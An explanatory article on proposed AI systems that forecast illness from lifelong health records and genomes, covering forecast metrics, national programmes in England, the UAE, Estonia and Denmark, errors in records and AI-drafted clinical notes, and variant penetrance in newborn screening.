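# AI early warning and prevention from lifelong patient records and genomes: how it works, its safety and its governance

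## What a lifelong health warning system is

A lifelong health warning system is a proposed form of medical care in which artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts a person's illnesses early enough for doctors to prevent them or limit the damage. The forecasts would draw on the person's genome, the full sequence of their DNA, and on a lifelong record, a single linked file of their diagnoses, tests, medicines and care that updates automatically from birth to death. A forecasting model, a program that has learned from past patients' histories which illnesses tend to follow which events, would re-estimate the person's risks whenever the file changed.

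No country runs a complete lifelong health warning system. Its parts exist separately, some in daily use and some in research, and several governments plan to join them. *Fit for the future* (2025), the UK government's ten-year plan for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, describes a service that would find and reduce disease risks "years - even decades" before symptoms appear.

### One imagined patient

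Suppose a girl, Mina, is born in 2032 in a country that has built the whole system. With her parents' consent, a laboratory sequences her genome, reading nearly all of her DNA from a small blood sample. Software compares the result with a reference sequence and lists the places where hers differs, called variants. There are several million of them, nearly all harmless, and none matches a treatable childhood disease. The software also adds up the small effects of many common variants into polygenic scores, one for each common disease. Mina's score for type 2 diabetes is in the top tenth of the population. That changes very little for now, because a baby's chance of developing type 2 diabetes in the next ten years is close to zero whatever her score.

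The record then fills up automatically. Vaccinations, a broken wrist, an asthma diagnosis at seven and every prescription are added wherever they happen, and the model recalculates each time. Hardly any of these recalculations matter. Then, at 31, Mina develops diabetes during a pregnancy. It clears after the birth, as it usually does, but women with this history have a much higher risk of type 2 diabetes later, so the model's estimate of her risk over the next ten years rises from 4% to 22% (the figures are invented). This is above the health service's alarm threshold of 15%, so her GP gets a message. A blood test shows that her sugar is raised but not high enough for diabetes, and the practice offers her a course on diet and exercise. Two years later she has lost weight, her blood sugar is normal, and the estimate has fallen to 12%.

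A careful GP could do all this today, and English guidance already recommends a yearly blood test after such a pregnancy. The system is meant to do it for every patient and for hundreds of diseases, including ones nobody would have thought to check for. It also has Mina's stored genome, which a GP's notes lack. If researchers discover in 2070 that one of her variants weakens the heart muscle, the laboratory can reanalyse the old sequence and her forecast will change, without a new sample or any change in her health.

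### The chain of parts

The warning system in Mina's story is a chain of six parts: record, genome, forecast, alarm, action and renewed forecast. Errors in each part carry over to the next. The record shows what has happened to a person and when, so a missing diagnosis distorts everything calculated from the record. The genome shows inherited risk, which usually shifts the odds only modestly because few variants have high penetrance (the share of carriers who develop the associated disease). The forecast is a list of probabilities, and a person has to decide how high a probability must be before the system alerts a doctor or patient. A lower threshold catches more future cases but also worries more people who would have stayed well.

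Action means whatever follows the message, from a repeat test to a medicine or an operation, and it is the only part of the chain that can improve anyone's health. Its results go into the record, which the model uses to renew the forecast. Successful action also makes the model harder to check afterwards, because if the diet course works and Mina never develops diabetes, her record looks the same as a false alarm.

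Losses at each step compound. If a model flags 80 of 100 people who will develop a disease, and 60% of those flagged come forward and accept treatment, 48 people get treated. If the treatment prevents the disease in a quarter of them, the system prevents 12 cases. Flagging 90 people instead of 80 would prevent one or two more cases, while persuading 90% of the original 80 to come forward and accept treatment would prevent six more.

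### How health services warn people now

Current screening also aims to give early warning, but it uses far less information about each person. In England, a midwife pricks a baby's heel a few days after birth and sends the blood for testing. In 2025 the test covered nine rare conditions, including cystic fibrosis, according to *Every baby in the UK to have DNA mapped* on the parenting site MadeForMums.

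The main tool for adults is screening, which offers tests to people without symptoms. Over 15 million people in England receive an invitation each year, and the UK government credits the programmes with saving around 10,000 lives annually. Invitations are based mainly on age and sex. A woman gets her first breast-screening invitation in her early fifties whether her inherited risk is half or three times the average. Lung screening is an exception because it is offered to people with a history of smoking.

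GPs also use calculators for single diseases. The best known in England is QRISK, which estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years from their age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and some existing illnesses. At 10% or more, national guidance advises GPs to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. QRISK is already a small warning system, with a record, a forecast, a threshold and an action. But it covers one group of diseases, doesn't use DNA, and updates its estimate only when someone runs it. Research models cover far more. Delphi-2M, published in 2025, estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from one medical history.

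Researchers are still studying how best to add genomes to such histories. At a Harvard conference on this question in late October 2026, specialists discussed how to merge genomic, molecular, clinical and lifestyle data into a single view of a patient (Feldscher, 2026, *Using genomics, AI to predict, prevent, and treat disease*).

### How to measure a forecast

Studies of these models often use five measures, which can give conflicting results for the same model. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 will develop diabetes within ten years, and a model flags 170 of the 1,000.

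Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the model flags. If 80 of the 100 future cases are among the 170 people flagged, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of people who will stay well whom the model does not flag. Here 90 of the 900 people who will stay well get a needless warning and 810 do not, so specificity is 90%.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who get the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%. This is the figure that matters to someone who has received a warning, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were going to fall ill, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 of them and 99 people who would stay well, so its positive predictive value would be about 7%.

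All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not, because it measures only how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen future case a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model gives two future cases risks of 30% and 12%, and five people who stay well risks of 25%, 10%, 8%, 5% and 3%, there are ten possible pairs of a case and a non-case. The case has the higher risk in every pair except 12% against 25%, so the AUC is 0.9.

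Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Of 200 people whom a model gives a 10% risk, about 20 should fall ill; if 40 do, the estimates are half what they should be. A model can have a good AUC and still make this error, because halving every risk in the example of seven people would change neither their order nor the AUC. The error matters when treatment depends on a risk threshold. A person whose true risk of a heart attack or stroke is 16% would appear to have a risk of 8%, below England's 10% threshold for statins.

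### What exists in late 2026

England's ten-year health plan covers the whole chain, from collecting data to preventing disease. By the end of the decade, the UK government wants a "genomics population health service" open to everyone, with genomic testing of all newborns and polygenic scores across the population. A genomic record would link to the single patient record, the planned national file joining GP, hospital and social care data. The NHS App would show people their risks of major conditions and alert them to screening suited to those risks, and local clinics would help them act on this information. The government cites Singapore as a model for encouraging healthier habits. Singapore's Healthy 365 app gives people points for walking, buying healthier food and attending screening, and had over a million participants by 2022.

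Much less is running so far. The NHS Genomic Medicine Service, which opened in 2018, carries out over 850,000 genetic tests a year for prenatal care, rare and inherited diseases, cancer and the choice of medicines. Genomics England, a government-owned company, is sequencing 100,000 newborns in a research project, the Generation Study. According to Genomics England's *Building the future of personalised, preventative care*, the study looks for more than 200 rare conditions that appear in the first years of life and can be treated by the NHS. Sequencing for every baby is less settled than the plan's summary suggests. The summary commits the NHS to universal newborn genomic testing, but the government describes universal sequencing at birth as a "longer-term ambition" that the study will inform, in a passage quoted in BioNews's *NHS ten year plan includes ambition to offer genome sequencing*.

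The plan's first steps for adults were due in 2026. In board papers from November 2026, NHS England said pilots would start across its regional boards in early 2027 (Bone, 2026, *Genomic medicine pilot programmes to start from 'early 2027', says NHS England*). The pilots cover areas including heart disease and pharmacogenomics, the use of genes to choose medicines and doses. A separate trial with Our Future Health, a research programme that plans to recruit five million volunteers, is to combine genetic and ordinary risk factors for heart disease into one score.

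Much of this depends on results that do not exist yet. Susan Mitchell, in the PHG Foundation's *Personalised health* (2025), welcomed the plan but noted an apparent assumption that the studies behind it will have positive findings and that the benefits will outweigh the risks. She added that genomics alone will not answer everything, because most illness comes from a combination of genes, social conditions and environment. Understanding Patient Data, a British group that works on public trust in the use of health records, found no roadmap for implementation and little detail on who would govern the data.

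The United Arab Emirates has sequenced far more genomes. Its national programme reached one million participants in November 2026, according to The National's *UAE approves national genomics masterplan to bring personalised medicine to all citizens* (2026). *الجينوم الإماراتي.. من فك الشفرة الوراثية إلى استشراف مستقبل الرعاية الوقائية* (2026), a state news agency text in Al Bayan, reports that from December 2026 about 900,000 participants can get a personal report on 214 inherited conditions and traits. Doctors are to treat the report as a reason for confirmatory tests, never as a diagnosis by itself. The text also describes a chat assistant that the programme has added to explain the reports, built on a version of OpenAI's GPT. The assistant matches a person's listed traits to approved medical text and does not analyse the genome.

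The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi (2025) introduced newborn sequencing at two hospitals in August 2025, with parental consent, to test for more than 815 treatable childhood conditions. Newborn testing is due to go nationwide in June 2027. Al Bayan credits the scheme with making a difference to more than 100 children in a year, but that figure has no comparison group.

Abu Dhabi has also joined genomes to records, mostly for researchers. A secure data environment that opened on 21 October 2026 holds about 950,000 whole genomes alongside more than two billion clinical records and insurance claims. England's national research library expects to hold over 500,000 genomes by 2030. Approved researchers in Abu Dhabi see the data without names and may take out only results that staff have checked. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi (2023) also agreed to let doctors see consenting participants'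 pharmacogenomic reports in the emirate's shared record, Malaffi. Hossain (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi Wants Health Systems To See Disease Coming* that the UAE's health minister said in October 2026 that people at risk would receive an action plan to take to their family doctor. Hossain also asked whether the benefits will reach the foreign residents who make up nearly nine in ten of the population. The national plan's target is to cover every Emirati citizen, and Abu Dhabi designed its newborn scheme for UAE nationals and the children of Emirati mothers.

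Estonia started with health records. Everyone there who has visited a doctor has an online health file, according to *Personalised medicine*, from the country's National Institute for Health Development. Estonia's biobank stores samples and data from 212,000 volunteers, over a fifth of the adult population, and links them to health records going back to 2004. *A bidirectional model for genomic research in the Estonian Biobank*, from the University of Tartu, reports that since early 2024 participants have been able to log in to a portal, see their polygenic risk of type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, and test how stopping smoking or losing weight would change their risk. More than 100,000 had done so by early 2025. The genetic data are less complete than the Emirati data because the biobank had read selected positions in every participant's DNA but had sequenced the whole genomes of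 only 2,800 people, with another 10,000 under way.

The portal did not send results to family doctors when it opened, but the biobank's director, Lili Milani, told the newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna that this was a long-term aim. Estonia has since gone further for one disease. In October 2026 it announced nationwide breast screening that takes account of a woman's genetic predisposition as well as her age when deciding whom to invite, as reported in Meditsiiniuudised's *Eesti naisi hakatakse rinnavähi sõeluuringule kutsuma ka geeniriski põhjal* (2026). Finnish researchers have tried a broader version on a small scale. They sent 3,177 biobank participants estimates of their ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes, coronary heart disease and blood clots in the veins, based on both genetic and ordinary risk factors, with a note for their doctor where needed.

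### Privacy, reliability, oversight and cost

Who may see and reuse a file that holds a person's medical history and genome, and what can that person do after a leak, when their DNA can't be replaced? Do the forecasts stay accurate over the years for every group of patients, and do people who receive a warning end up healthier than they would have been otherwise? Which authority approves and monitors a model, and who is responsible when a warning is wrong or never comes? Who pays for the sequencing, follow-up tests and extra appointments? In its *Impact statement* (2026), the UK government judged that a full assessment of the costs and benefits of its own plan was not yet feasible.

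## How a birth-to-death record is built and where it is wrong

Software assembles a lifelong record from entries that doctors, nurses, laboratories and pharmacists make mostly to treat the patient or to get paid, and rarely for forecasting. What a forecasting model can learn depends on how each entry was made, and every step between the consulting room and the merged file can lose or change information.

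### From a visit to a history

Mina, the imagined patient from the previous section, sees her GP at 28 because she is always tired. The GP orders a blood test, writes a note in ordinary language and picks codes from a standard list. English practices use SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of more than 350,000 terms, with separate codes for tiredness, type 2 diabetes and a family history of diabetes. Hospitals in England and Denmark use ICD-10, an international classification in which E11 stands for type 2 diabetes and O24.4 for diabetes that starts in pregnancy. The codes matter more than the note here because models such as Delphi-2M learn from diagnosis codes and the ages at which they appear.

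The entry then has to reach other services. If the laboratory and the practice use the same message format, the blood result arrives as a number with a unit and a date, which software can compare with earlier results. A hospital letter may arrive as a plain document, so someone at the practice has to read it and re-enter the diagnosis by hand.

Other systems must also match the Mina at the hospital to the Mina at the practice, and in most cases a personal number is enough. England's NHS number has ten digits, the last of which is there to catch typing errors. To calculate it, a computer multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adds the products, divides by 11 and subtracts the remainder from 11. For the sample number 943 476 5919, the sum is 299, the remainder is 2 and the last digit is 9. Mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring ones produces a number that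 fails this check. But the check can't help when a receptionist clicks on the wrong patient in a list, because that patient's number is valid too.

When a record lacks a patient number, matching software compares names, birth dates, sexes and postcodes. It can miss a match and split one person's history in two, or make a false match and add somebody else's illnesses to a person's record. Once the records are linked, software puts the events in date order, removes duplicates and applies a rule where sources disagree, for instance where one lists a penicillin allergy and another lists none.

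### Denmark's registries

Denmark has linked health data in this way for decades. Since 1968 every resident has had a ten-digit personal number, which the state issues at birth or on immigration. The Danish National Patient Registry has recorded hospital admissions since 1977 and outpatient and emergency visits since 1995. Other registers record cancers, causes of death and prescriptions collected from pharmacies. They all use the same number, so researchers can link them without guessing which records belong to the same person. The model Delphi-2M was tested on Danish data.

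Denmark's national hospital registry began in 1977, so in 2026 nobody much older than 49 has hospital admissions on file from birth. The registry also leaves out family doctors' diagnoses. Someone whose family doctor manages their type 2 diabetes may appear only as a buyer of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribe for other conditions. Denmark switched from ICD-8 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in 1994, so a jump in a disease around that year may reflect the new codes rather than more cases.

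A 2015 review of the registry by Schmidt and colleagues found that the positive predictive value of its codes ranged from below 15% to 100%. The range is wide partly because rarity lowers the predictive value of a code, as it does for a warning. If clerical errors give a disease code to one in every 1,000 people who don't have the disease, a disease with 50 true cases among 100,000 people will also have about 100 false ones. A model that covers many rare diseases will use many codes with this problem.

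### England's single patient record

England has the personal number but lacks the joined record. Some areas have shared care records that clinicians can open across local services, but these cover only their own region. The national Summary Care Record, used for urgent care, holds limited information such as medicines and allergies, as the law firm Hill Dickinson explains in *The Single Patient Record*. As an example of the harm from such gaps, the government's fact sheet on the new record, *Health Bill* (2026), cites a 2025 inquiry into the deaths of 611 women during pregnancy or in the following year. The inquiry found that fragmented care and poor communication between services played a significant part in nearly half of the deaths.

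The single patient record is meant to hold a person's medical history from birth. Pulse's *Single patient record to include primary, secondary and social care data* reproduces the health department's list of contents, which covers diagnoses, measurements such as blood pressure, scans, laboratory results, procedures, prescriptions, care plans, and key contacts with GPs and hospitals. Adult social care will be added later. The early years will be less complete for older people than for children, because many adults' early notes exist only on paper.

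The government plans to introduce the record by type of care, starting with maternity and frailty. By March 2027 it wants to connect existing shared care records to give clinicians better access to the records of at least 80% of patients. From 2028 every patient should be able to see a core set of data in the NHS App. Cancer, mental health and other areas are due to follow over the next two years, and by 2030 the whole population should have the full range.

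The law behind this timetable was not in place in early December 2026. The Health Bill entered the Commons on 14 May and finished committee stage on 16 July, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). By late October it had reached committee stage in the Lords, for which the Health Foundation prepared a *Briefing* (2026). On 1 December an opinion article, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026), still described the government as seeking to establish the record through the bill. Hill Dickinson points out that the bill would only let ministers introduce the record through regulations, which would need consultation and then approval by both Houses. The 2028 date therefore looks more exposed to delay than the March 2027 step, which depends on records that already exist.

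Ministers had not chosen the technology when they introduced the bill. The record could merge all sources into a single list or show them side by side with their origins visible, and this choice will affect every forecast. Gerard Bulger, a GP commenting under the Pulse article, favoured the second design, which he said works well in Australia. He warned that merging even allergies is fraught, and that doctors code diseases too differently for one combined record. A forecasting model needs a single timeline, but software can build one and still keep the origin of every entry.

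### Common faults

The most obvious fault in a birth-to-death record is missing information. The record may omit care from private clinics or abroad, medicines bought without a prescription, and illnesses that people never take to a doctor. These gaps aren't random. A blood test is in the file because somebody was worried enough to order it, and a person with no entries for ten years may be very healthy or may have been unable to get an appointment. The later section on accuracy covers how such gaps mislead Delphi-2M.

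Clinicians also choose codes for reasons other than precision. In the United States, a doctor who orders a test has to justify the bill, and the code for a suspected disease can stay in the record after the test comes back negative. English GPs have received payments since 2004 for keeping registers of certain conditions, which encourages careful coding of those conditions but not of others. A busy doctor may pick the first term in the search results.

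Clinicians also often start a note by pasting in the previous one, so a medicine the patient no longer takes or a suspected illness can reappear for years and look as if several doctors had confirmed it. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) examined over 100 million notes from one American health system and found that about half of the text duplicated earlier notes about the same patient.

The date on a diagnosis is usually the day a clinician entered it, which can be long after the disease began. Type 2 diabetes, for example, can be present for years before anyone tests for it. When a patient changes practice, staff may enter an old illness under the date of registration, so a childhood disease appears to have begun at 45. A model trained on these dates predicts the day of diagnosis, and a warning one year before that day may come several years after the disease began.

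### Errors in notes written by AI

Many clinicians now use an AI scribe to draft their notes. The software records and transcribes the conversation, then uses a language model to write a note, which the clinician should check and sign. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that measured errors in these drafts report widely different figures.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, to rate AI-drafted notes of their own consultations from a two-month pilot in 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3%, the doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and rated the notes from memory, though usually on the same day as the visit.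 The errors included a diabetes diagnosis the patient did not have and a spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's own.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. The consultations were recordings with actors, transcripts from a public research set and scenarios that the researchers wrote, so no real patient was involved. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each possible error, and a third broke ties. At least one error survived in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented names, sexes and dates are excluded, which a scribe connected to a patient's file might have avoided.

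Some of these errors would damage a forecast directly. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold the drug during a heart attack. Other notes listed planned tests as done, or attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. One dated a symptom that had started "last December" to a year that contradicted the patient's age.

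The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told the same checking model to apply a lenient standard instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their samples counted as faulty. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But both also judged every error they saw that the model had rejected to be genuine, so their agreement is weak evidence that the strict standard was the right one.

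Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of these errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The 1.47% rate is much lower than the others, but if errors fall independently, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one.

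In a scribe vendor's 2025 comparison, summarised by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found invented content in 20% of physicians' notes and 31% of AI notes on the same visits. In an independent test of eleven products on five standard cases, AI notes also scored below human ones on every measure of quality.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented facts because there is nothing on the page to question. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* suggests that clinicians may notice omissions less often than visible errors, and automatic checkers have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI checkers pairs of notes, one sound and one with a planted error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact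 was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

Patients who need an interpreter face an extra risk, because AI scribes can copy the interpreter's errors into their records. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that in simulated visits with 20 planted interpreter errors, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. For mistakes in the patient's own words, the figures were 8 and 10 out of 10. Such errors could make forecasts less accurate for people who already have more trouble getting care.

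All these figures describe drafts, and none of these studies measured how many errors remain after a clinician signs. Taylor and colleagues found that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes untouched. This hints that some errors may remain, although some of the untouched notes will have needed no changes.

### How one wrong diagnosis travels

At 28, Mina tells her GP that her father has diabetes and takes metformin. The scribe writes that Mina herself has type 2 diabetes and should continue her metformin. The GP is running late and signs the note. Software suggests a code to match the text, and E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, enters her record.

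From then on the forecasting model treats her as someone with diabetes. It stops estimating her chance of developing the disease and raises her estimated risks of kidney disease, sight loss and heart attack. She gets invitations to diabetic eye screening. Her blood sugar is normal at every test, which looks like well-controlled diabetes.

The worst effect comes three years later. In the previous section, diabetes during pregnancy raised Mina's forecast from 4% to 22%, and the alarm led to a diet and exercise course. With the false code in place, the maternity team believes she has long-standing diabetes and may record the pregnancy that way. The forecast then doesn't jump, no alarm goes out, and nobody offers her the course.

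A mistaken diabetes code can be copied into the hospital's system and perhaps into a research dataset. If many records contain the same mistake, a later model trained on them will learn that people with diabetes stay healthier than they actually do, and it will underestimate the risk for people who have the disease.

Software could catch this error early with a simple rule that flags any diabetes code with no raised blood sugar result and no diabetes prescription in the record. The GP could then check the code before any forecast used it. Rules like this work less well for illnesses such as migraine or depression, which have no laboratory test.

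### Watches and chatbots

Wearable devices could fill some of the gaps between clinic visits. Diseases develop continuously, but a medical record gains an entry only when something brings the patient to a clinic. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch and presents a model trained on both medical records and wearable data from UK Biobank, a research programme with half a million volunteers. The model forecast better than models trained on either kind of data alone, with the largest gains over long periods. However, the programme's wearable data come mainly from a wrist sensor that about 100,000 people wore for a week, which is far short of lifelong monitoring.

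Data from consumer devices has gaps because people take a watch off to charge it or stop wearing it when they are ill. It can also include someone else's readings if the owner lends the watch to a relative. A new model or a software update can shift the readings in a way that may look like a change in the wearer's heart. Richer and fitter people are more likely to wear these watches, so a system that relies on them will have the least data on the people at highest risk.

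Patients have also begun to link their records to chatbots. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, lets users in the United States connect medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. The chatbot works on a copy of the record, including any errors in it. What a patient types in, such as a new symptom or a herbal remedy, stays in the chat unless the patient also tells a doctor. The government expects patients to be able to add to the single patient record over time. The record's designers will have to mark such entries clearly, because a symptom that a patient reports is a different kind of evidence from a diagnosis that a doctor confirms.

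### Finding and correcting errors

Patients are well placed to spot mistakes in their records, especially omissions, because they were present at every visit. Most patients in England can read their GP record in the NHS App, though they may have to ask the practice for older entries, and hospital information is patchier. Errors worth looking for include diagnoses they never had, missing allergies, medicines they stopped long ago and letters about somebody else.

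To correct an error, a patient asks the practice or hospital that made the entry. UK data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The organisation normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, the patient can complain to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator.

Factual errors, such as a wrong birth date or another person's test result, are easy to correct. A diagnosis is harder because it is a professional opinion. A doctor who stands by it can refuse to remove it, though the patient can ask for a note of the disagreement. Even when the doctor agrees that it was wrong, staff usually keep the original entry and mark it as wrong, because the record must also show what earlier clinicians acted on. If Mina never had diabetes but her GP marks the diagnosis as "resolved", a forecasting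 model will still count her as someone who once had it. The GP needs to mark the code as an error, and the model has to ignore codes with that mark.

The correction must then reach every copy. Under current law, an organisation that corrects data should tell everyone it has shared the data with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The single patient record could make this easier. The government says in its *Health Bill* fact sheet that patients will be able to request amendments. According to the impact assessment quoted by Pulse, ministers could also require care providers and their suppliers to update their own systems when the central record changes. These updates would spread a new mistake just as fast, so each change needs a visible author, date and source.

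## What a genome can say about future illness

Unlike a medical record, a genome barely changes after birth, and sequencing machines read most of it accurately. It is harder to work out what a variant means for somebody who is still well.

Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, come mainly from rare variants in a single gene, and finding one can be enough to change a person's care. Common diseases such as type 2 diabetes usually involve thousands of common variants that each shift the odds very slightly, so estimating a person's genetic risk requires a polygenic score. Few people carry a rare variant that matters, whereas everybody has a polygenic score for each disease, though most scores are close to average.

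### How laboratories classify a rare variant

Laboratories sort variants in disease genes into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. Under American guidelines from 2015, which laboratories in many countries follow, "likely" means at least 90% certainty. To choose a class, scientists check whether other patients with the disease have the same variant, whether it is inherited along with the disease in their families, how it affects the gene's protein, and how common it is among healthy people.

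The last check compares how common the disease and the suspected variant are. Suppose a disease affects one person in 50,000, and one person in 1,000 carries the variant. A million people would include 20 patients and 1,000 carriers, so even if every patient carried the variant, 98% of carriers would not have the disease.

Laboratories reclassify variants as databases grow. Mersch and colleagues (2018) reviewed one American laboratory's cancer-gene tests on 1.45 million people. The laboratory had reclassified about 8% of the distinct variants it first called uncertain, roughly nine in ten of them to benign or likely benign. Warning people about every uncertain variant would therefore frighten many of them needlessly, but a laboratory that never rechecked these variants would miss the few that turn out to be harmful.

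Knowledge of what an inherited variant means for future illness can build up slowly. In 2005, researchers identified an inherited variant called T790M in EGFR, a gene that helps control cell growth. Later work on carriers, reported in HealthDay's *Study identifies familial germline EGFR T790M variant in lung cancer*, included 36 people with no cancer diagnosis. Fifteen of them had had chest scans, and nine of the 15 had lung nodules, small spots that may be harmless or early cancers. One of the nine was 28 years old and had more than ten nodules.

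Studies of people who come to researchers' attention because of cancer in the family can't show how dangerous a variant is for carriers in general. A much broader estimate for one rare inherited variant came in September 2026, from genetic and health data on more than 3.3 million volunteers. Carriers had about 25 times the lung cancer risk of non-carriers, according to Harvard Medical School's *Rare Inherited Genetic Mutation Is One of Strongest Indicators Yet*. Software could now look for the variant in any genome already on file.

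Oceanu (2026) reported in *De ce fac cancer pulmonar oameni care nu au fumat niciodată?* that, among people who have never smoked, carriers have more than 60 times the risk of lung cancer. A carrier's actual risk depends on the baseline. If two in 1,000 people who never smoked would get lung cancer over some period (an invented figure), a 60-fold risk would mean 120 in 1,000. England's lung screening would not invite a carrier who had never smoked. Jaclyn LoPiccolo, the study's first author, said that carriers could be offered CT scans if further research confirms a benefit.

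### Penetrance in practice

Doctors usually discover a harmful variant in families where several people are ill. *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* explains that these families give estimates of penetrance, the share of carriers who become ill, that are too high, because researchers found the families through members who were already ill. Large collections of DNA from people not selected for a disease give less biased estimates.

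Certain variants of the RET gene cause medullary thyroid cancer. In families with the riskiest variants, surgeons may remove a child's thyroid as a precaution, so an inflated risk estimate could lead to needless surgery on a healthy child. Two large studies cited in *Expert consensus on the reporting and clinical follow up of individuals* found harmful RET variants in four to six of every 10,000 people, far more than are known to have the inherited syndrome. Carriers' risk of this cancer by age 75 was 2.2% in UK Biobank and 19.3% among patients of Geisinger, an American health system. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average, while a health system's patients are more often ill and have more tests, which probably explains part of the gap.

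Studies that start from sick children can make a genetic test look more predictive than it is. The ASCO Post's *Can newborn genetic testing identify cancer predisposition genes* describes the sequencing of 11 cancer genes in stored newborn blood spots from children who later developed cancer. All six children with medullary thyroid cancer had a harmful RET variant, so sequencing at birth would have flagged them all, a sensitivity of 100%. But most RET carriers flagged this way would never have developed the cancer.

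Other genes show similar patterns. *Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants* found that among 1,356 UK Biobank participants with variants that affect cholesterol, blood sugar or similar traits, 42% to 56% showed the expected trait, depending on the trait. Carriers of variants linked to inherited blindness are also less likely to develop it than doctors had assumed, according to HealthDay's *Population penetrance of inherited retinal degeneration linked genotypes lower than expected* (2025).

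Some variants that look harmful in healthy people may also be harmless. Geneticists examined 734 variants that seemed to disable genes linked to severe early disease, in people with no sign of it, and found an explanation for the absence of disease in 701 cases. For example, a variant may lie in a part of the gene that the body skips, or a second variant nearby may cancel it out. For the most severe childhood diseases, reading the DNA carefully may therefore prevent more false alarms than estimating penetrance better.

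This problem is most acute for newborn programmes because they test babies who have no symptoms. In *Long-term Penetrance of Disease Variants in Genes Prioritized for Genomic Newborn Screening*, Gold, Zouk and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to carriers by adulthood. They searched about 505,000 adults for harmful variants in 54 genes that at least three-quarters of 238 rare-disease experts had recommended for newborn sequencing. About one adult in 650 had a combination that can cause disease.

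Some of these adults were patients in a Boston hospital biobank, where 82 carried such variants. Diagnosis codes linked 32 of the 82 (39%) to the matching disease. When the researchers read the full records, they found symptoms or a diagnosis in 49 (60%), including 25 people who had symptoms but no genetic diagnosis. They then invited undiagnosed carriers to a clinic. One who came had avoided sugary food all their life, a classic sign of hereditary fructose intolerance that was missing from their records. A forecasting model trained on diagnosis codes would underestimate the risk from these variants.

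The researchers had only codes for UK Biobank, and these identified 51 of 665 carriers (7.7%). To allow for missed cases, they added the gap of about 21 percentage points they had found in Boston, which gave 28.4%. This assumes that codes miss cases in the same share of all carriers among British volunteers as among American hospital patients. If codes instead miss the same proportion of actual cases in both groups, the estimate is about 12%. Biobanks also contain few people who had severe childhood disease, because many of them died young or were too ill to join, which lowers every estimate.

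Gold and colleagues concluded that their results support adding these genes to newborn screening. In their data, two in five carriers in the hospital group, whose median age was over 61, had no recorded sign of the disease.

Screening programmes have to choose which conditions to include despite such gaps. The European project Screen4Care scores penetrance as low (under 20%), intermediate or high (over 80%). According to *TREAT*, it gives a disease with no data the intermediate score so that missing evidence alone does not exclude it. Low penetrance doesn't always rule a disease out. In long QT syndrome, a disorder of the heart's electrical rhythm, experts recommend preventive treatment for carriers even when their heart tracing is normal, and *The History of and Advances in Newborn Screening* treats this recommendation as sufficient reason to include the disease.

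### England's Generation Study

The Generation Study filters variants heavily before parents receive any result. Staff take blood from the umbilical cord or sometimes the baby's heel. Software searches the genome for variants in 463 genes linked to 209 conditions. It flags a variant only if a database or expert list already marks it as harmful, or if the variant would disable a gene whose loss causes the disease. It does not look for variants of uncertain significance. A clinical scientist reviews every flagged variant, and a specialist then arranges further tests, which for most conditions do not rely on DNA.

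Kaplanis, Deen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening*, tested this filter on 34,410 people, mostly adults, who had not been chosen for having a rare disease. They estimated that 3% to 5% of babies would have a variant needing human review and that fewer than 1% would have one worth reporting. They dropped one gene, linked to a serious hormone disorder, after the software flagged variants in it more than 30 times as often as the disease occurs.

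The filter also misses cases. It picked up 80.8% of 545 patients whose genetic diagnosis was already known. Most of the missed variants were missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another, and the databases did not list them. At that rate, the filter would miss about one affected baby in five. The true share missed could be higher, because variants that have already explained a patient's illness are more likely to be in a database. It could also be lower, because some of the patients had forms of disease that the study does not look for in babies.

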